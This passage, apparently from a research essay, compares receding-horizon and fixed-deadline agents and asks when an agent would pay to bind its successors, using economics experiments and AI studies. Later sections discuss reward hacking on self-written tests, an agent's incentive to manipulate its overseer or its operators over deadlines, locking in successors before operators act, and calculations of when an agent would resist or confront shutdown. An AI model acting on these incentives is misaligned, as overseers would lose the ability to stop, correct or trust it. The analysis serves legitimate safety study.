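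A lock may also have to withstand a later self's attempts to break it. If self 1 could create its binding successor without using any units, the successor would spend 300 units at each step and have nothing left for step 4. An unbound self 2, if one still existed, would include step 4 in its planning. Under logarithmic utility, spending nothing at a step gives a utility of negative infinity, so self 2 would give up almost everything it had to break the lock.

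Finally, self 1 has to be sure that the binding will do what it wants. Strotz paid for a lock by taking a nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, which meant losing interest, but uncertainty lowers what a lock is worth. A well-designed successor would adapt to news as its maker would have wished, so the danger for the agent lies mainly in a rigid lock or a faulty design. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the successor's plan proves wrong, in which case each unit it spends counts as only half a unit, while an unbound agent would have adjusted without loss. The most that self 1 would pay is then

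$$P = 900 - 600\cdot 2^{q}.$$

With no risk, this gives 300 units. A 20 per cent risk lowers the figure to about 211, and once the risk reaches about 58 per cent, self 1 would rather leave its later selves free.

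## Cases that blur the contrast

So far, the moving window has been part of what the receding-horizon agent wants. A window can also move because an agent can't see further ahead, or because its designers wanted to save computation. Such an agent may spend and replan exactly as a receding-horizon agent does and still have no use for a binding successor. A fixed-deadline agent does have a use for a binding successor if it expects its deadline to move.

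### Short sight without short care

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe agents that are perfectly patient but forecast badly. Such an agent gives every date equal weight. When it imagines a future reward, it gets only a noisy impression of how good the reward will be, and the noise grows with distance. It therefore moves its estimate towards what rewards of that kind are usually worth. If they are worth zero on average, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to distance, then the agent's average estimate of a reward $u$ at distance $d$ is

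$$\frac{u}{1+\alpha d},$$

where $\alpha$ is the variance of the noise added per step, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. An observer would see hyperbolic discounting, although the agent doesn't discount at all.

In one example, a driver sees a distant pothole. The driver would lose 2 units by steering around it and 4 by hitting it, but most potholes do about 1 unit of damage and this one is hard to make out. The noise in the driver's view has nine times the variance of pothole damage, so the driver's estimate of the damage averages only 1.3 units. The driver therefore stays on course and loses 4. The driver cared about the damage all along and would have steered away with a better view.

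These agents' preferences also reverse predictably as the rewards get closer. Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ can have 10 units at one date or 12 units five steps later. Fifty steps before the first date, its average estimates of the two rewards are 1.67 and 1.85, so it leans towards the 12. When the 10 units are available immediately, it values them at 10 and the later reward at 8, so it tends to take the 10.

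A sophisticated agent with hyperbolic weights would give up some reward to lock in the 12 units. Gabaix and Laibson's agent would not. Its first choice was right, but it can't be sure of that because it doesn't know the true rewards. Its later self wants the same thing and has all the relevant information the earlier self had, plus some more. The later self will therefore do better on average over all the choices the agent might face, and a lock would lose that advantage.

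The same reasoning applies to a sharp cut-off. In the spending problem with 900 units and logarithmic rewards, suppose the agent will live for five steps and cares about all of them, but can see only three at a time. It spends 300, then 200, then 133.3, just as the receding-horizon agent with $H=3$ does. At step 3 it sees the end of its life, so it also spends 133.3 at each of the last two steps.

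The receding-horizon agent would give up as many as 300 units for a successor bound to spend everything by step 3. Such a successor would be disastrous for the short-sighted agent because it would leave nothing for steps 4 and 5. If the short-sighted agent had known about all five steps, it would have spent 180 units at each. By its own standards, it loses about 50 units by finding out late, so it should give up at most that much for a longer view at the start, and nothing for a bound successor.

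This conclusion depends on the agent treating its later change of mind as new information. An agent certain that nothing lay beyond step 3 would think a later self that saved for step 4 was mistaken, and might try to stop it. An agent might also have better reasons to distrust its later self, such as the possibility that someone could feed that self false information.

An agent may neglect later rewards because it foresees them poorly or because it cares less about them. One way to tell which is to improve its foresight and see whether its choices change. Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging. If the monkeys really cared less about later rewards, their choices should not depend so much on how the task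 looks.

### Seeing later dates and not caring

Economists who model people with short planning windows don't always make clear whether those people fail to foresee later dates or don't care about them. Park and Feigenbaum (2018), in *Bounded rationality, lifecycle consumption, and Social Security*, describe consumers who "only foresee the future over a subset of their life span". That sounds like a failure to foresee, as does an earlier model in Park's 2012 dissertation, *Intertemporal Choices with Temporal Preferences*, in which people replan as they learn about new income. But Cottle Hunt and Findley interpret the 2018 model as one in which people have full information about later dates and don't care about them when they decide. Such people would have the receding-horizon agent's motive to bind, unlike people who merely fail to foresee.

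*Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, which Feigenbaum wrote alone, contains a clear case of short care. The household knows that it will earn income after its window closes, but places no value on what it will consume then. Suppose two households each earn 100 units at each of ten steps, can borrow freely without interest, and have logarithmic rewards and a window of three steps:

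- The household that can't see past its window counts on 300 units of income over three steps. It spends 100 at every step and never has to revise its plan.
- The household that sees everything but cares about only three steps counts on all 1,000 units. It plans to spend 333 at each of the next three steps and nothing afterwards. Its next self then spreads the remaining 667 over a new window of three, and spends only 222.

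The second household would give up as much as a third of its lifetime income to hold its later selves to its original plan, while the first would give up nothing because its later selves already do what it expects.

### A window that saves computation

Engineers often use a moving window for a reason that has nothing to do with what they value. Model predictive control, a standard way to run machines and industrial processes, repeats a simple loop:

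1. Measure the present state of the system.
2. Use a model of the system to find the best sequence of actions for the next $H$ steps.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Move the window forward by one step and start again.

Replanning lets the controller correct for disturbances and errors in its model, and planning only $H$ steps ahead keeps each calculation manageable. But the cut-off can distort the plan. For example, a controller that heats a building and counts only the next 24 hours will plan to turn the heating off shortly before the end, since leftover warmth has no value in its calculation. It may never act on that part of the plan, because the end moves later each time it replans.

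The usual remedy is to add an estimate of what the state at the end of the window is worth. Woodford (2018), in *Finite Planning Horizons*, gives an economic version, in which a household plans its spending $c$ for the present period and the next $k$. Leaving out uncertainty, it maximises

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+k}\beta^{\tau-t}\,u(c_\tau)\;+\;\beta^{k+1}\,v(b_{t+k+1}),$$

where $\beta$ is an ordinary discount factor, $u$ is the utility of spending, $b_{t+k+1}$ is the wealth left at the end of the window, and $v$ is the household's estimate of what that wealth is worth. Xie (2019), in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy Interaction under Limited Foresight*, also values the end of the plan in this way.

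How the estimate treats dates beyond the window determines whether it removes the conflict between selves. Suppose a program has 1,000 units to spend over ten steps, with logarithmic rewards. It is meant to maximise total reward over all ten steps but can plan only two steps at a time.

| What the program adds at the end of its window | Spent at step 1 | Spent at step 2 | Do its plans agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
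| nothing | 500 | 250 | no |
| the value of the stock if three more steps always remained | 200 | 160 | no |
| the true value of the stock for the steps that remain | 100 | 100 | yes |

With $n$ steps remaining after the window, the true value of a stock $b$ is $n\log(b/n)$, because the best plan spends it evenly. The program starts with $n=8$ and must use $n=7$ at the next step. If it always uses $n=3$, the estimate only extends its receding horizon by three steps, and it behaves exactly like a receding-horizon agent with $H=5$.

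More generally, the conflict disappears if $v$ gives each end state the value of acting optimally from there on. Looking one step further then never changes the plan. A constant error in $v$ does not affect the plan, since the agent only compares end states. Other errors matter less if the agent discounts and the window is long. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a window of 100 steps, the end state's value has a weight of about 0.6 per cent.

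Exact estimates are rarely available. In a 2020 version of *Finite Planning Horizons*, Woodford explains that a planner cuts its search short because following every branch would take too much computation. It plans ahead because it can't learn and store an exact value for every situation. Instead, it judges an end state by a few features whose average value it has learned from experience, much as a chess program scores a position. The agents in *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) use a cruder rule. They optimise over an infinite future, but forecast economic conditions for only $N$ periods and assume that conditions stay constant after that. Some disagreement between successive plans is therefore normal in such systems.

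Such systems would not necessarily bind their successors. If the program in the table really aims at the ten-step total and discovers that its two-step method is wasteful, it has no reason to force its next self to spend the second 500 units. It would choose a better planner and use it for its present decision too.

The classification changes if the two-step calculation also decides what will act next. A program is a receding-horizon agent, whatever its designers intended, if it chooses everything, including its successor, by the total reward in its window with nothing added at the end. The standard loop is naive, meaning that it plans as if the rest of its sequence will be carried out, so it still would not give up reward to get a binding successor.

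### Savers whose plans keep sliding

In Caliendo and Aadland's model, someone with a ten-year planning window who will retire at 65 does not start saving for retirement until 55. Each year after that brings another year of retirement into the window, so the saver cuts spending further. This reproduces a pattern in household data, where spending rises until middle age and then falls.

These savers are harder to classify than the two households above because their window limits both what they consider and what they plan to pay for. Cottle Hunt and Findley deliberately build both limits into their version because, they argue, a person who meant to hold savings past the end of the window would be planning for later consumption or for heirs, and so would not be truly short-sighted.

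In their study of Save More Tomorrow, workers can't touch the savings before retirement, when the savings start to pay a pension. A worker who saw the pension coming could undo the effect by borrowing more or saving less elsewhere. Earlier work that Cottle Hunt and Findley cite finds that people with hyperbolic weights do this when they can borrow easily, so the programme hardly helps them. In the study, workers with short windows don't offset the savings because the pension starts after the period they plan for.

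Cottle Hunt and Findley report headline gains of 50 per cent of lifetime consumption for a one-year window and 1 per cent for a fifteen-year window, but they calculate the two figures at different contribution rates. If every worker contributes 60 per cent of each pay rise, the gains for windows of one, five and fifteen years are 55, 13 and 3 per cent. A gain of 13 per cent means a participant could give up 13 per cent of consumption throughout life and still be as well off as a similar worker outside the programme.

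These gains cover a whole life, but until 60 a worker with a five-year window sees only a smaller pay rise. If the worker just can't picture life further ahead, a clear picture of life at 70 might be enough to make the programme attractive at 30. If the worker sees that picture and still doesn't care, the only binding commitment worth paying for is one that ensures the money is spent by 35. The large lifetime gains are compatible with either case, so they are little evidence of what the worker would choose. They show how much an outsider who cares about the whole life could achieve by binding the worker.

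### A window of one step

An agent with $H=1$ counts only the reward at the present step. Any successor acts after that step, so apart from the immediate gain or loss from creating one, the agent values all successors equally and has no reason to bind them.

The one-step agent also has very little reason to refuse to build any particular successor. An agent with $H=10$ would turn down a successor with a hundred-year plan if that successor gave up rewards in the next nine steps, but the one-step agent would build it for any immediate reward, however small. The kind of successor it builds therefore depends on who gives it that reward.

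*MONA* puts an overseer in that position. At each step $i$, the method trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the present state, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. All the foresight in the objective comes from the overseer. In a test with a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. Training with *MONA* led to lower measured rewards but better programs, judged by high-quality tests that the model had not seen.

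A theorem in *MONA* states that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the present state and reward and all later ones, while a *MONA* agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. A *MONA* agent would therefore build whichever successor the overseer approves of most at the time, such as an exact copy if the overseer prefers one. It also has reason to make a hundred-year planner sound like a good idea if it can. The paper acknowledges this incentive to manipulate the source of approval.

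The one-step window also depends on when the overseer gives its approval. *MONA* requires approval to be a forecast, made without seeing what the action led to. If an overseer instead waits ten steps and bases its approval on the results, the agent's reward for step 1 depends on what happens up to step 11, its reward for step 2 on what happens up to step 12, and so on. The agent then has a receding window of eleven steps, and the motive to bind returns. The experiments support this, since the agent could again learn schemes that ran over several steps when approval depended on outcomes.

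A single step can also be long. In the paper, a step lasts until the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, and the paper warns that very long or consequential steps are hard to evaluate. An agent that writes and launches an entire program in one step could do a great deal within a one-step window.

### A deadline that operators extend

The fixed-deadline agent has the same preferences as its later selves as long as its deadline doesn't change. But people who find the agent useful may keep it running by replacing the date in its goal with a later one. The weight on the steps between the two dates then changes from 0 to 1, so the agent fails the test for time consistency, just as the receding-horizon agent does.

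In the spending problem, the motive to bind can be strong. The agent has 900 units and a deadline at step 3, so it plans to spend 300 at each step. Just before step 3, its operators move the deadline to step 6. The agent then spreads its last 300 units over four steps and spends 75 at step 3. Self 1 values spending 300, 300 and 75 the same as spending a steady 189 per step, which would take only 567 units. It would therefore give up as many as 333 units for a successor that keeps the old deadline. The receding-horizon agent with $H=3$ would give up 300.

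If self 1 thinks the extension will happen with probability $p$, the most it would pay is

$$900\left(1-4^{-p/3}\right).$$

| Chance of an extension | Most that self 1 would pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 41 |
| 50% | 186 |
| 100% | 333 |

An agent that expects its deadline to be extended has reason to lock in the original date beforehand, while one that is sure its deadline will hold does not. It might create a separate program with the old date written into it, or sign a contract that uses up the stock before the operators can act. Once the extension has taken effect, the agent no longer objects, because the new date is now its goal.

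A fixed-deadline agent becomes a receding-horizon agent if its operators postpone the deadline by one step at every time step. The agent's code always contains a calendar date, but its weights over time are those of a moving window.

*To Plan, or Not to Plan?* (Cottle Hunt, Neumuller and Shivdasani, 2022) models households that choose each period how many periods ahead to plan. A longer plan takes more effort, and a plan that includes retirement means spending less now. In the model, young households plan about 25 years ahead on average, and they tend to plan less far ahead as they get older.

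A household that plans 20 years ahead at age 40 and 19 years ahead at 41 has kept the same end date, so it sticks to its plan. If it still plans 19 years ahead at 42, its end date is now a year later and it has to plan afresh. In the simulations by Cottle Hunt and colleagues, households go through periods when the end date stays fixed and periods when it moves. They reach retirement with just over half the wealth they would have had if they had always planned for their whole remaining lives. The simulations assume that households do not foresee the changes in their end date, so they would not pay to prevent them.

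A designer could avoid the conflict by defining the goal as the total reward up to whatever deadline the operators finally set. The agent then treats an extension as new information about an uncertain date, and stays consistent for the same reason that an agent with a randomly timed deadline does. But if the extra steps bring positive rewards, the agent gains from every extension, and so has a reason to persuade its operators to grant one.

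## Whether people and machines bind their later selves

People often disagree with their later selves, so if disagreement is a reason to bind a successor, they should often pay to bind themselves. Some do, and Strotz gives the example of Christmas Clubs, savings plans that paid poor interest but held members to a schedule of deposits. But Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't do so far more often.

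Part of Strotz's answer was that uncertainty makes it worth keeping options open. For the other part, he supposed that most people are born with inconsistent weights, but that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their weights were geometric. In some people the training changes the weights themselves, so they have no need to bind their later selves. The rest behave consistently most of the time, with occasional splurges and binges.

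### The value of flexibility

Sixty years later, Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, still called demand for commitment "a problematic prediction, since we see so little of it". In Laibson's model, whether a person who puts off a task wants a commitment depends on how much the cost of their time varies, what delay costs them, how well they foresee their own procrastination, and what the commitment costs. With realistic values, the costs of committing often outweighed the benefits the person perceived. Laibson concluded that demand for commitment is a special case.

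An invented example shows how uncertainty can remove the demand. Suppose that doing a task tomorrow would bring a later benefit of 10 units. For today's self, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so it wants tomorrow's self to do the task whenever the effort is less than 10. Tomorrow's self is present-biased, with $\beta=0.7$, so it values the benefit at only 7 and does the task only if the effort is less than 7. Today's self can sign a contract that forces tomorrow's self to do the task however much effort it takes. The table leaves out the factor of 0.7 that today's self applies to both effort and benefit.

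| Cost of the effort tomorrow | Value if tomorrow's self is free | Value under the contract | Gain from the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 or 10, equally likely | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 13, equally likely | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

Every row has the same average cost, 8, and the same strength of present bias. As the cost becomes less predictable, a free self gains more from choosing when to work, and the contract forces work on days when neither self would want to do it. Even in the first row, a fee of 2 units or a tedious form would be enough to deter today's self from signing the contract.

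### A savings account with a lock

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested whether people would choose to lock up their own savings. With a rural bank in the Philippines, they created an account whose owners could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen themselves, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so a customer with consistent weights had no obvious reason to want it.

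The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. Of these, 167 also paid a small fee for a savings box that only the bank could unlock. After a year, clients who received the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about \$8) more than a control group. The difference was about 80 per cent of what the clients had held at the start.

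Savings varied widely around the average. About half of those who opened an account never added to their first deposit, and only 6 of the 62 who chose a target amount reached it within the year. But of the 110 accounts with a target date that matured during the year, owners left the money in 109. Another group of clients received the same home visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of the account. Their average savings did not differ clearly from those of clients offered the account, although clients offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their balance.

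Before the offer, the researchers asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month. Later in the survey, they asked whether clients would prefer 200 pesos in six months or a larger sum in seven. About 27 per cent were less patient in the near choice than in the distant one, as a present-biased person would be. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the statistical evidence for this is modest. For men, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

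Ashraf and colleagues point out that someone could give these answers without a reason to bind a later self. A person might discount differently between particular calendar dates and keep those relative weights as the dates approach. Such a person, like a fixed-deadline agent, would have no use for the lock. Random answers would not predict demand for the lock either. The link between women's answers and their choice of account is therefore some evidence that these women knew their later selves would disagree with them.

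Another 20 per cent of clients showed the opposite pattern. They were willing to wait a month now, but less willing to wait from the sixth month to the seventh. A receding window that ends between the sixth month and the seventh would produce the same answers, because it would include both payments in the near choice but only the smaller payment in the distant one.

Ashraf and colleagues regard these answers as mostly noise, partly because the answers did not predict who opened an account. Some of the women who answered this way also had plenty of money at the time and expected to be short of it six months later, which could explain their answers without a receding window. But people with a receding window would not want this account anyway, for the same reason that they would have no use for the illiquid asset in Laibson's 1997 model.

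### Commitments that people break

An agent that wants to bind its later self also has to choose a strong enough commitment. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied this with 913 low-income people in the Philippines. Everyone received a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account. Half were also offered an account that committed them to regular instalments, with a default penalty that they set themselves and that went to charity. A quarter were offered the same kind of withdrawal lock Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

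Twenty-seven per cent of those offered the instalment account accepted it, and 55 per cent of these defaulted, paying penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. John doubts that bad luck explains most of the defaults, because people tended either to stop right after the opening deposit or to complete the plan. Sudden expenses would have stopped more of them partway. The account still raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times as much as the withdrawal lock did.

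John's explanation is that many people knew they had a problem but underestimated it. In the task example, suppose the effort is certain to be 8 and the contract charges a fee if tomorrow's self doesn't do the task. With $\beta=0.7$, tomorrow's self weighs 8 against 7 plus the fee, so the fee must exceed 1. Someone who believes their $\beta$ is 0.75 will think any fee above 0.5 is enough. If they choose 0.6, they will put the task off anyway and lose the fee. They would have been better off with no contract or a much larger fee.

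The data fit this account. John measured self-knowledge by combining people's inconsistent choices with their reports of temptation. At a given level of inconsistency, people with more self-knowledge were less likely to open the instalment account, but when they did, they set higher penalties and defaulted less.

John also compares earlier experiments with commitments that offered no other benefit. Many people in them failed to do what they had committed to:

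| Commitment | Accepted | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal lock, Ashraf and colleagues | 28% | 50% made another deposit |
| Withdrawal lock, John | 42% | 21% made another deposit |
| Instalments with a penalty, John | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Promise to deposit a future tax refund | 37% | 43% |
| Savings lost unless a smoker passes a nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
| Prepaid visits to a doctor for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% made at least one visit |
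| Stake lost after 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% |

Accepting a commitment is therefore poor evidence that it will hold, and uncertain evidence that the person wanted to bind a later self.

### Contracts to visit the gym less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between \$80 with no conditions and \$80 only if they made enough visits over the next four weeks. The conditional payment's only advantage is the pressure it puts on a member's later selves to go to the gym. Even so, 64 per cent chose it when it required at least 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required at least 12 and 32 per cent when it required at least 16.

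The researchers also offered reverse contracts, which paid \$80 only to members who visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these, though hardly anyone should want to force their later selves to exercise less. About half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many of the choices resulted from misjudging what the contracts were worth.

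The researchers also measured how much members cared about changing their later behavior in a way that comes closer to the price of a binding successor. Suppose a member expects to make 8 visits at a certain payment per visit. Raising the payment by \$1 would bring the member about \$8. If the member would give up \$9 for the raise, the extra dollar is what they would pay to have their later selves visit more often. On average, members valued each extra visit by their later selves at between \$1.78 and \$3.00. Members did want to influence their later selves, but those who wanted it most were no more likely to accept the contracts.

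Some members, chosen at random, received information about their own past attendance and learned that people at the gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This information increased the amount they would pay to change their later behavior but made them less likely to accept a contract for more visits. This fits the example of the task. People who understand their own inconsistency find a well-designed influence more attractive, but they also see how likely they are to fail a strict condition and lose the money.

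Carrera and colleagues estimate an average $\beta$ of 0.55, while members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. By the same estimates, the people who accepted the contracts to visit more often lost between about \$8 and \$19 each on average, even though they exercised more. A simple subsidy for each visit would have done more good.

### Effort, certainty and optimism

Choices about money may be a poor test of inconsistency, because people can save or borrow and so need not spend a payment when they receive it. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) therefore compared choices about payments with choices about when to do real work. Participants showed very little inconsistency over money and considerably more over effort. Those who showed more present bias in scheduling their work were also more likely to want a device that would hold them to their schedule. This is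 some of the better evidence that disagreement between earlier and later selves makes people want to bind themselves.

The amount of disagreement may depend on how researchers measure it. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was about to start. Present bias was much greater when workers were certain their choice would take effect. Experiments in which a choice might not count could therefore underestimate the disagreement.

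People can also break their plans because their forecasts were wrong. In another effort experiment, Breig, Gibson and Shrader studied how people responded to information about their past choices. Excessive optimism could explain the results, but present bias alone could not. A person who expects next week to be quieter than it will be sees no reason to buy a lock today and, like the driver in the pothole example, needs a better forecast.

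### Planning programs that put things off

The evidence from machines is much thinner. It comes mostly from programs whose designers chose their weights and gave them no way to bind themselves.

Lamont and colleagues placed a planning agent in a small simulated world with two actions. One always gave 4 units of reward immediately. The other gave nothing until the agent had chosen it six times in a row, and then gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always chose the large reward collected 33,000 units, and one that always chose the small reward collected 792.

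With one setting of hyperbolic weights, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start working towards the large one. It never started, so it ended with 792 units. If it could have held its next self to the plan, it would have had 1,000 units after seven steps.

This clearly demonstrates a naive agent's problem, but the weights may not have caused it. Under the paper's formula, the agent should have valued starting immediately at about 100 units and starting one step later at about 89, so it should have started immediately. The agent also became more far-sighted when its weights fell more steeply, the opposite of what should happen. The cause may be the agent's approximate planning search or a difference between the program and the printed formula.

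The experiment also contains something close to a receding-horizon agent, although the researchers did not set out to build one. The agent searched only ten steps ahead, and in one run its geometric discount factor was 1, so it gave full weight to the next ten steps and ignored the rest. The researchers recorded no inconsistent actions for this agent, and it collected the full 33,000 units.

But their test compared each action only with the plan from one step earlier, and the plans do show some disagreement. An agent five steps away from the large reward would sometimes plan to collect it and then take the small reward for the other five steps in its window, because that left too little time to earn the large reward again. When those steps came, the agent could see further ahead and started working towards the next 1,000. By its earlier self's count, it gave up 20 units out of 1,020. A binding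 successor would have been worth at most 20 units to that earlier self, because the most valuable plans in this world fitted almost entirely inside the window.

### Freezing the weights from outside

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues built a learning agent that discounted future rewards approximately hyperbolically. They trained it to predict rewards at several geometric discount rates and then mixed the predictions. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* criticised the method because the mixture stayed the same however long the agent had been running, so the agent in effect restarted its discounting at every step.

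In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) changed the agent's mixture of discount factors as time passed, so that it kept the weights it had given to future rewards at the start. Suppose an agent starts with equal shares of two discount factors, 0.5 and 0.9. After five steps, a reward has lost most of its weight under the first factor, so the correct shares for the remaining steps are about 5 and 95 per cent. An agent that goes back to equal shares will be more impatient than it originally planned to be.

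The researchers compared the two methods on 50 Atari video games. The agent with frozen weights did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. It also did considerably better than a version of the older agent that received the elapsed time as input, so information about time alone did not explain the result.

Moghimi and colleagues attribute the gains to time consistency, but some may come from patience. Freezing hyperbolic weights makes an agent more patient as it ages, and many games reward patience. A receding-horizon agent with frozen weights would instead give its score no weight once its first window closed. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do better when it keeps to one set of weights, but it doesn't show that an agent would choose to do so, because the designers imposed the commitment.

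Outsiders can also take advantage of an agent that doesn't foresee its own changes of mind. Akagi and Kurashima study this mathematically in *Delta Matters* (2026). They build on a 2014 model that represents a task as a network of smaller steps. The agent picks the path that looks easiest given its present bias, takes one step and then plans again. In their version, the agent receives a reward only if it reaches a goal by a deadline, such as exercising for 30 hours in a month.

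An agent with geometric weights either finishes such a task or never begins. A present-biased agent may begin and then give up if its $\beta$ is below a threshold. If the effort a step takes rises with the square of the progress made in it, and there is no other discounting, the threshold is between 0.50 and 0.71. (Estimates of $\beta$ for people range from about 0.5 to 0.9.) Someone who wants free work from such an agent can set a goal slightly out of its reach. The agent works towards the goal, abandons it and receives nothing. Akagi and Kurashima warn that doing this to people raises ethical concerns, partly because repeated failure could undermine their confidence. A naive agent would not buy protection against such goals, because at every step it expects to finish.

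### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have let an artificial agent choose its successor while varying the agent's horizon between a fixed deadline and a receding window. None appears to have measured what a language model would give up to bind its own later steps, either. Asking a language model whether it would prefer \$100 today or \$110 next month could not replace these experiments, because the model has learned from text by people and may give a typical human answer that has little to do with what it aims at when it acts.

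The spending problem would make a better test. Researchers could give 900 units each to an agent with $T=3$ and an agent with $H=3$, and offer each a successor that must spend everything by step 3. The fixed-deadline agent and a naive receding-horizon agent should give up nothing for this successor, but a receding-horizon agent that foresees its later behavior should give up as many as 300 units.

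As a control, modeled on the experiment with gym members, the researchers could also offer a successor that must save part of the stock for after step 3. Neither agent should want it, so an agent that paid for both kinds of successor would probably have misunderstood the offer.

### From people to software

Some of the reasons people rarely bind themselves would apply less to a program. People need a bank, a contract or a cooperative friend, which can mean fees, lost interest and effort. A program with access to its own settings could write a deadline into them with almost no expense or effort. It could also change a copy of itself, leaving the original available if the change goes wrong.

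Software could also avoid much of the conflict between commitment and flexibility. The contract in the task example did badly under uncertainty because it forced the work even on days when the effort was high. Today's self would do better to hand over to a successor that shares its weights and decides after learning how much effort the task takes. This successor does the task whenever the effort is below 10, which is worth 2, 2 and 3.5 units in the table's three cases, and it never does worse than a free self.

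People can seldom buy anything like this, because they can lock up their money but cannot install their present weights in their later selves. Strotz's closest example is the firm that manages an actor's finances. People's low demand for locks is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can build a successor with frozen weights. It is better evidence about an agent limited to crude methods, such as spending a budget in advance or deleting a tool that its later self might use.

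Even a program that can rewrite itself may lack information about which permissions, data or computing power the later steps will need, and a successor with the right weights is of little use without them. The program may also write the weights down incorrectly, and the risk of a faulty design makes a binding successor less valuable, as in the spending problem.

An agent can read its own weights if its designers wrote them into its code. A trained system may know its weights no better than the gym members knew theirs, so it might choose commitments that are too weak or pointless. Unlike people, though, it may be able to run a copy of itself in a simulated later situation and watch what the copy does, which would be an easy way for a naive agent to become a sophisticated one.

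An agent might end up with a binding successor without understanding why it needs one. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, describes how people may join organisations that restrict their freedom simply because the members have done well in the past. Naive people can choose this way as easily as sophisticated ones, since they only have to compare results.

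A naive receding-horizon agent could do the same if it tried several programs and kept the one with the best record. Suppose it tests two programs on the spending problem, one with a deadline at step 3 and one unbound. If the agent compares their rewards over three steps, it will pick the program with the deadline. If the trial runs for ten steps, the program with the deadline will have nothing left to spend after step 3, so the agent will pick the unbound one.

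## What the choice of successor means for stopping and correcting an agent

Operators sometimes need to switch an agent off or change its goal at an unplanned time. The more reward the agent would lose, the stronger its reason to resist.

### What each agent loses by being stopped

Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward at every step until operators switch it off. If operators stop a fixed-deadline agent with $T=100$ just before step 90, it loses the eleven units it would have earned from steps 90 to 100. A receding-horizon agent with $H=20$ loses twenty units whenever operators stop it.

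| Stopped just before | Loss, fixed deadline $T=100$ | Loss, receding horizon $H=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 100 | 20 |
| step 50 | 51 | 20 |
| step 81 | 20 | 20 |
| step 90 | 11 | 20 |
| step 100 | 1 | 20 |
| step 101 or later | 0 | 20 |

The fixed-deadline agent has more reward to lose from shutdown until step 81, so a distant deadline is worse for operators at first than a short moving window. Neither agent is indifferent to shutdown inside its window. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. If an agent's choices meet six conditions and it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, it will reliably act to prevent its shutdown when doing so requires no sacrifice. Thorstad points out that a real agent may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh this preference, but the two agents here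 have only their rewards.

An agent usually loses something by resisting its operators, and *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* calculates how much it would give up to do so. In the paper's model, operators shut the agent down with probability $p$ at each step. The agent can end this risk permanently by giving up one step's reward and a further $C$ units. When $p = 0.01$ and rewards have geometric weights with $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent expects about 50 units if it cooperates and $99 - C$ if it confronts the operators, so it confronts them if $C$ is below about 49.

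With a hard cut-off and $n$ steps left in the window, the same comparison gives a threshold of

$$C < (n-1) - \frac{1-0.99^{\,n}}{0.01}.$$

For the receding-horizon agent, $n$ is always 20 and the threshold is about 0.8 units. The fixed-deadline agent's threshold is about 36 units at step 1, but from step 87 on it would not confront the operators even if $C$ were zero. The receding-horizon agent's incentive to confront them is small because a shutdown within the next 20 steps is unlikely, but the incentive persists at every step.

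### Notice and compensation

The agents also respond differently to advance notice. If operators announce at step 50 that they will stop the agent at step 90, the fixed-deadline agent counts a loss of eleven units from then on. The receding-horizon agent counts no loss at step 50, because its window ends at step 69. It first counts a loss at step 71, when step 90 enters its window, and the loss grows to twenty units by step 90.

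Operators could use this to get the receding-horizon agent to precommit to being switched off. For a tiny reward, the agent at step 50 would help them install a timer that switches it off at step 90 and that its later selves cannot reach. The fixed-deadline agent would need a reward of at least eleven units for the same help.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a method called indifference, which adjusts an agent's reward so that it does equally well whether or not a certain event happens. The fixed-deadline agent becomes indifferent to being stopped at step 90 if it receives eleven units of reward as compensation. All its selves agree on this amount, and if operators always give it the reward for the steps that remain, its total comes to 100 units whenever they stop it.

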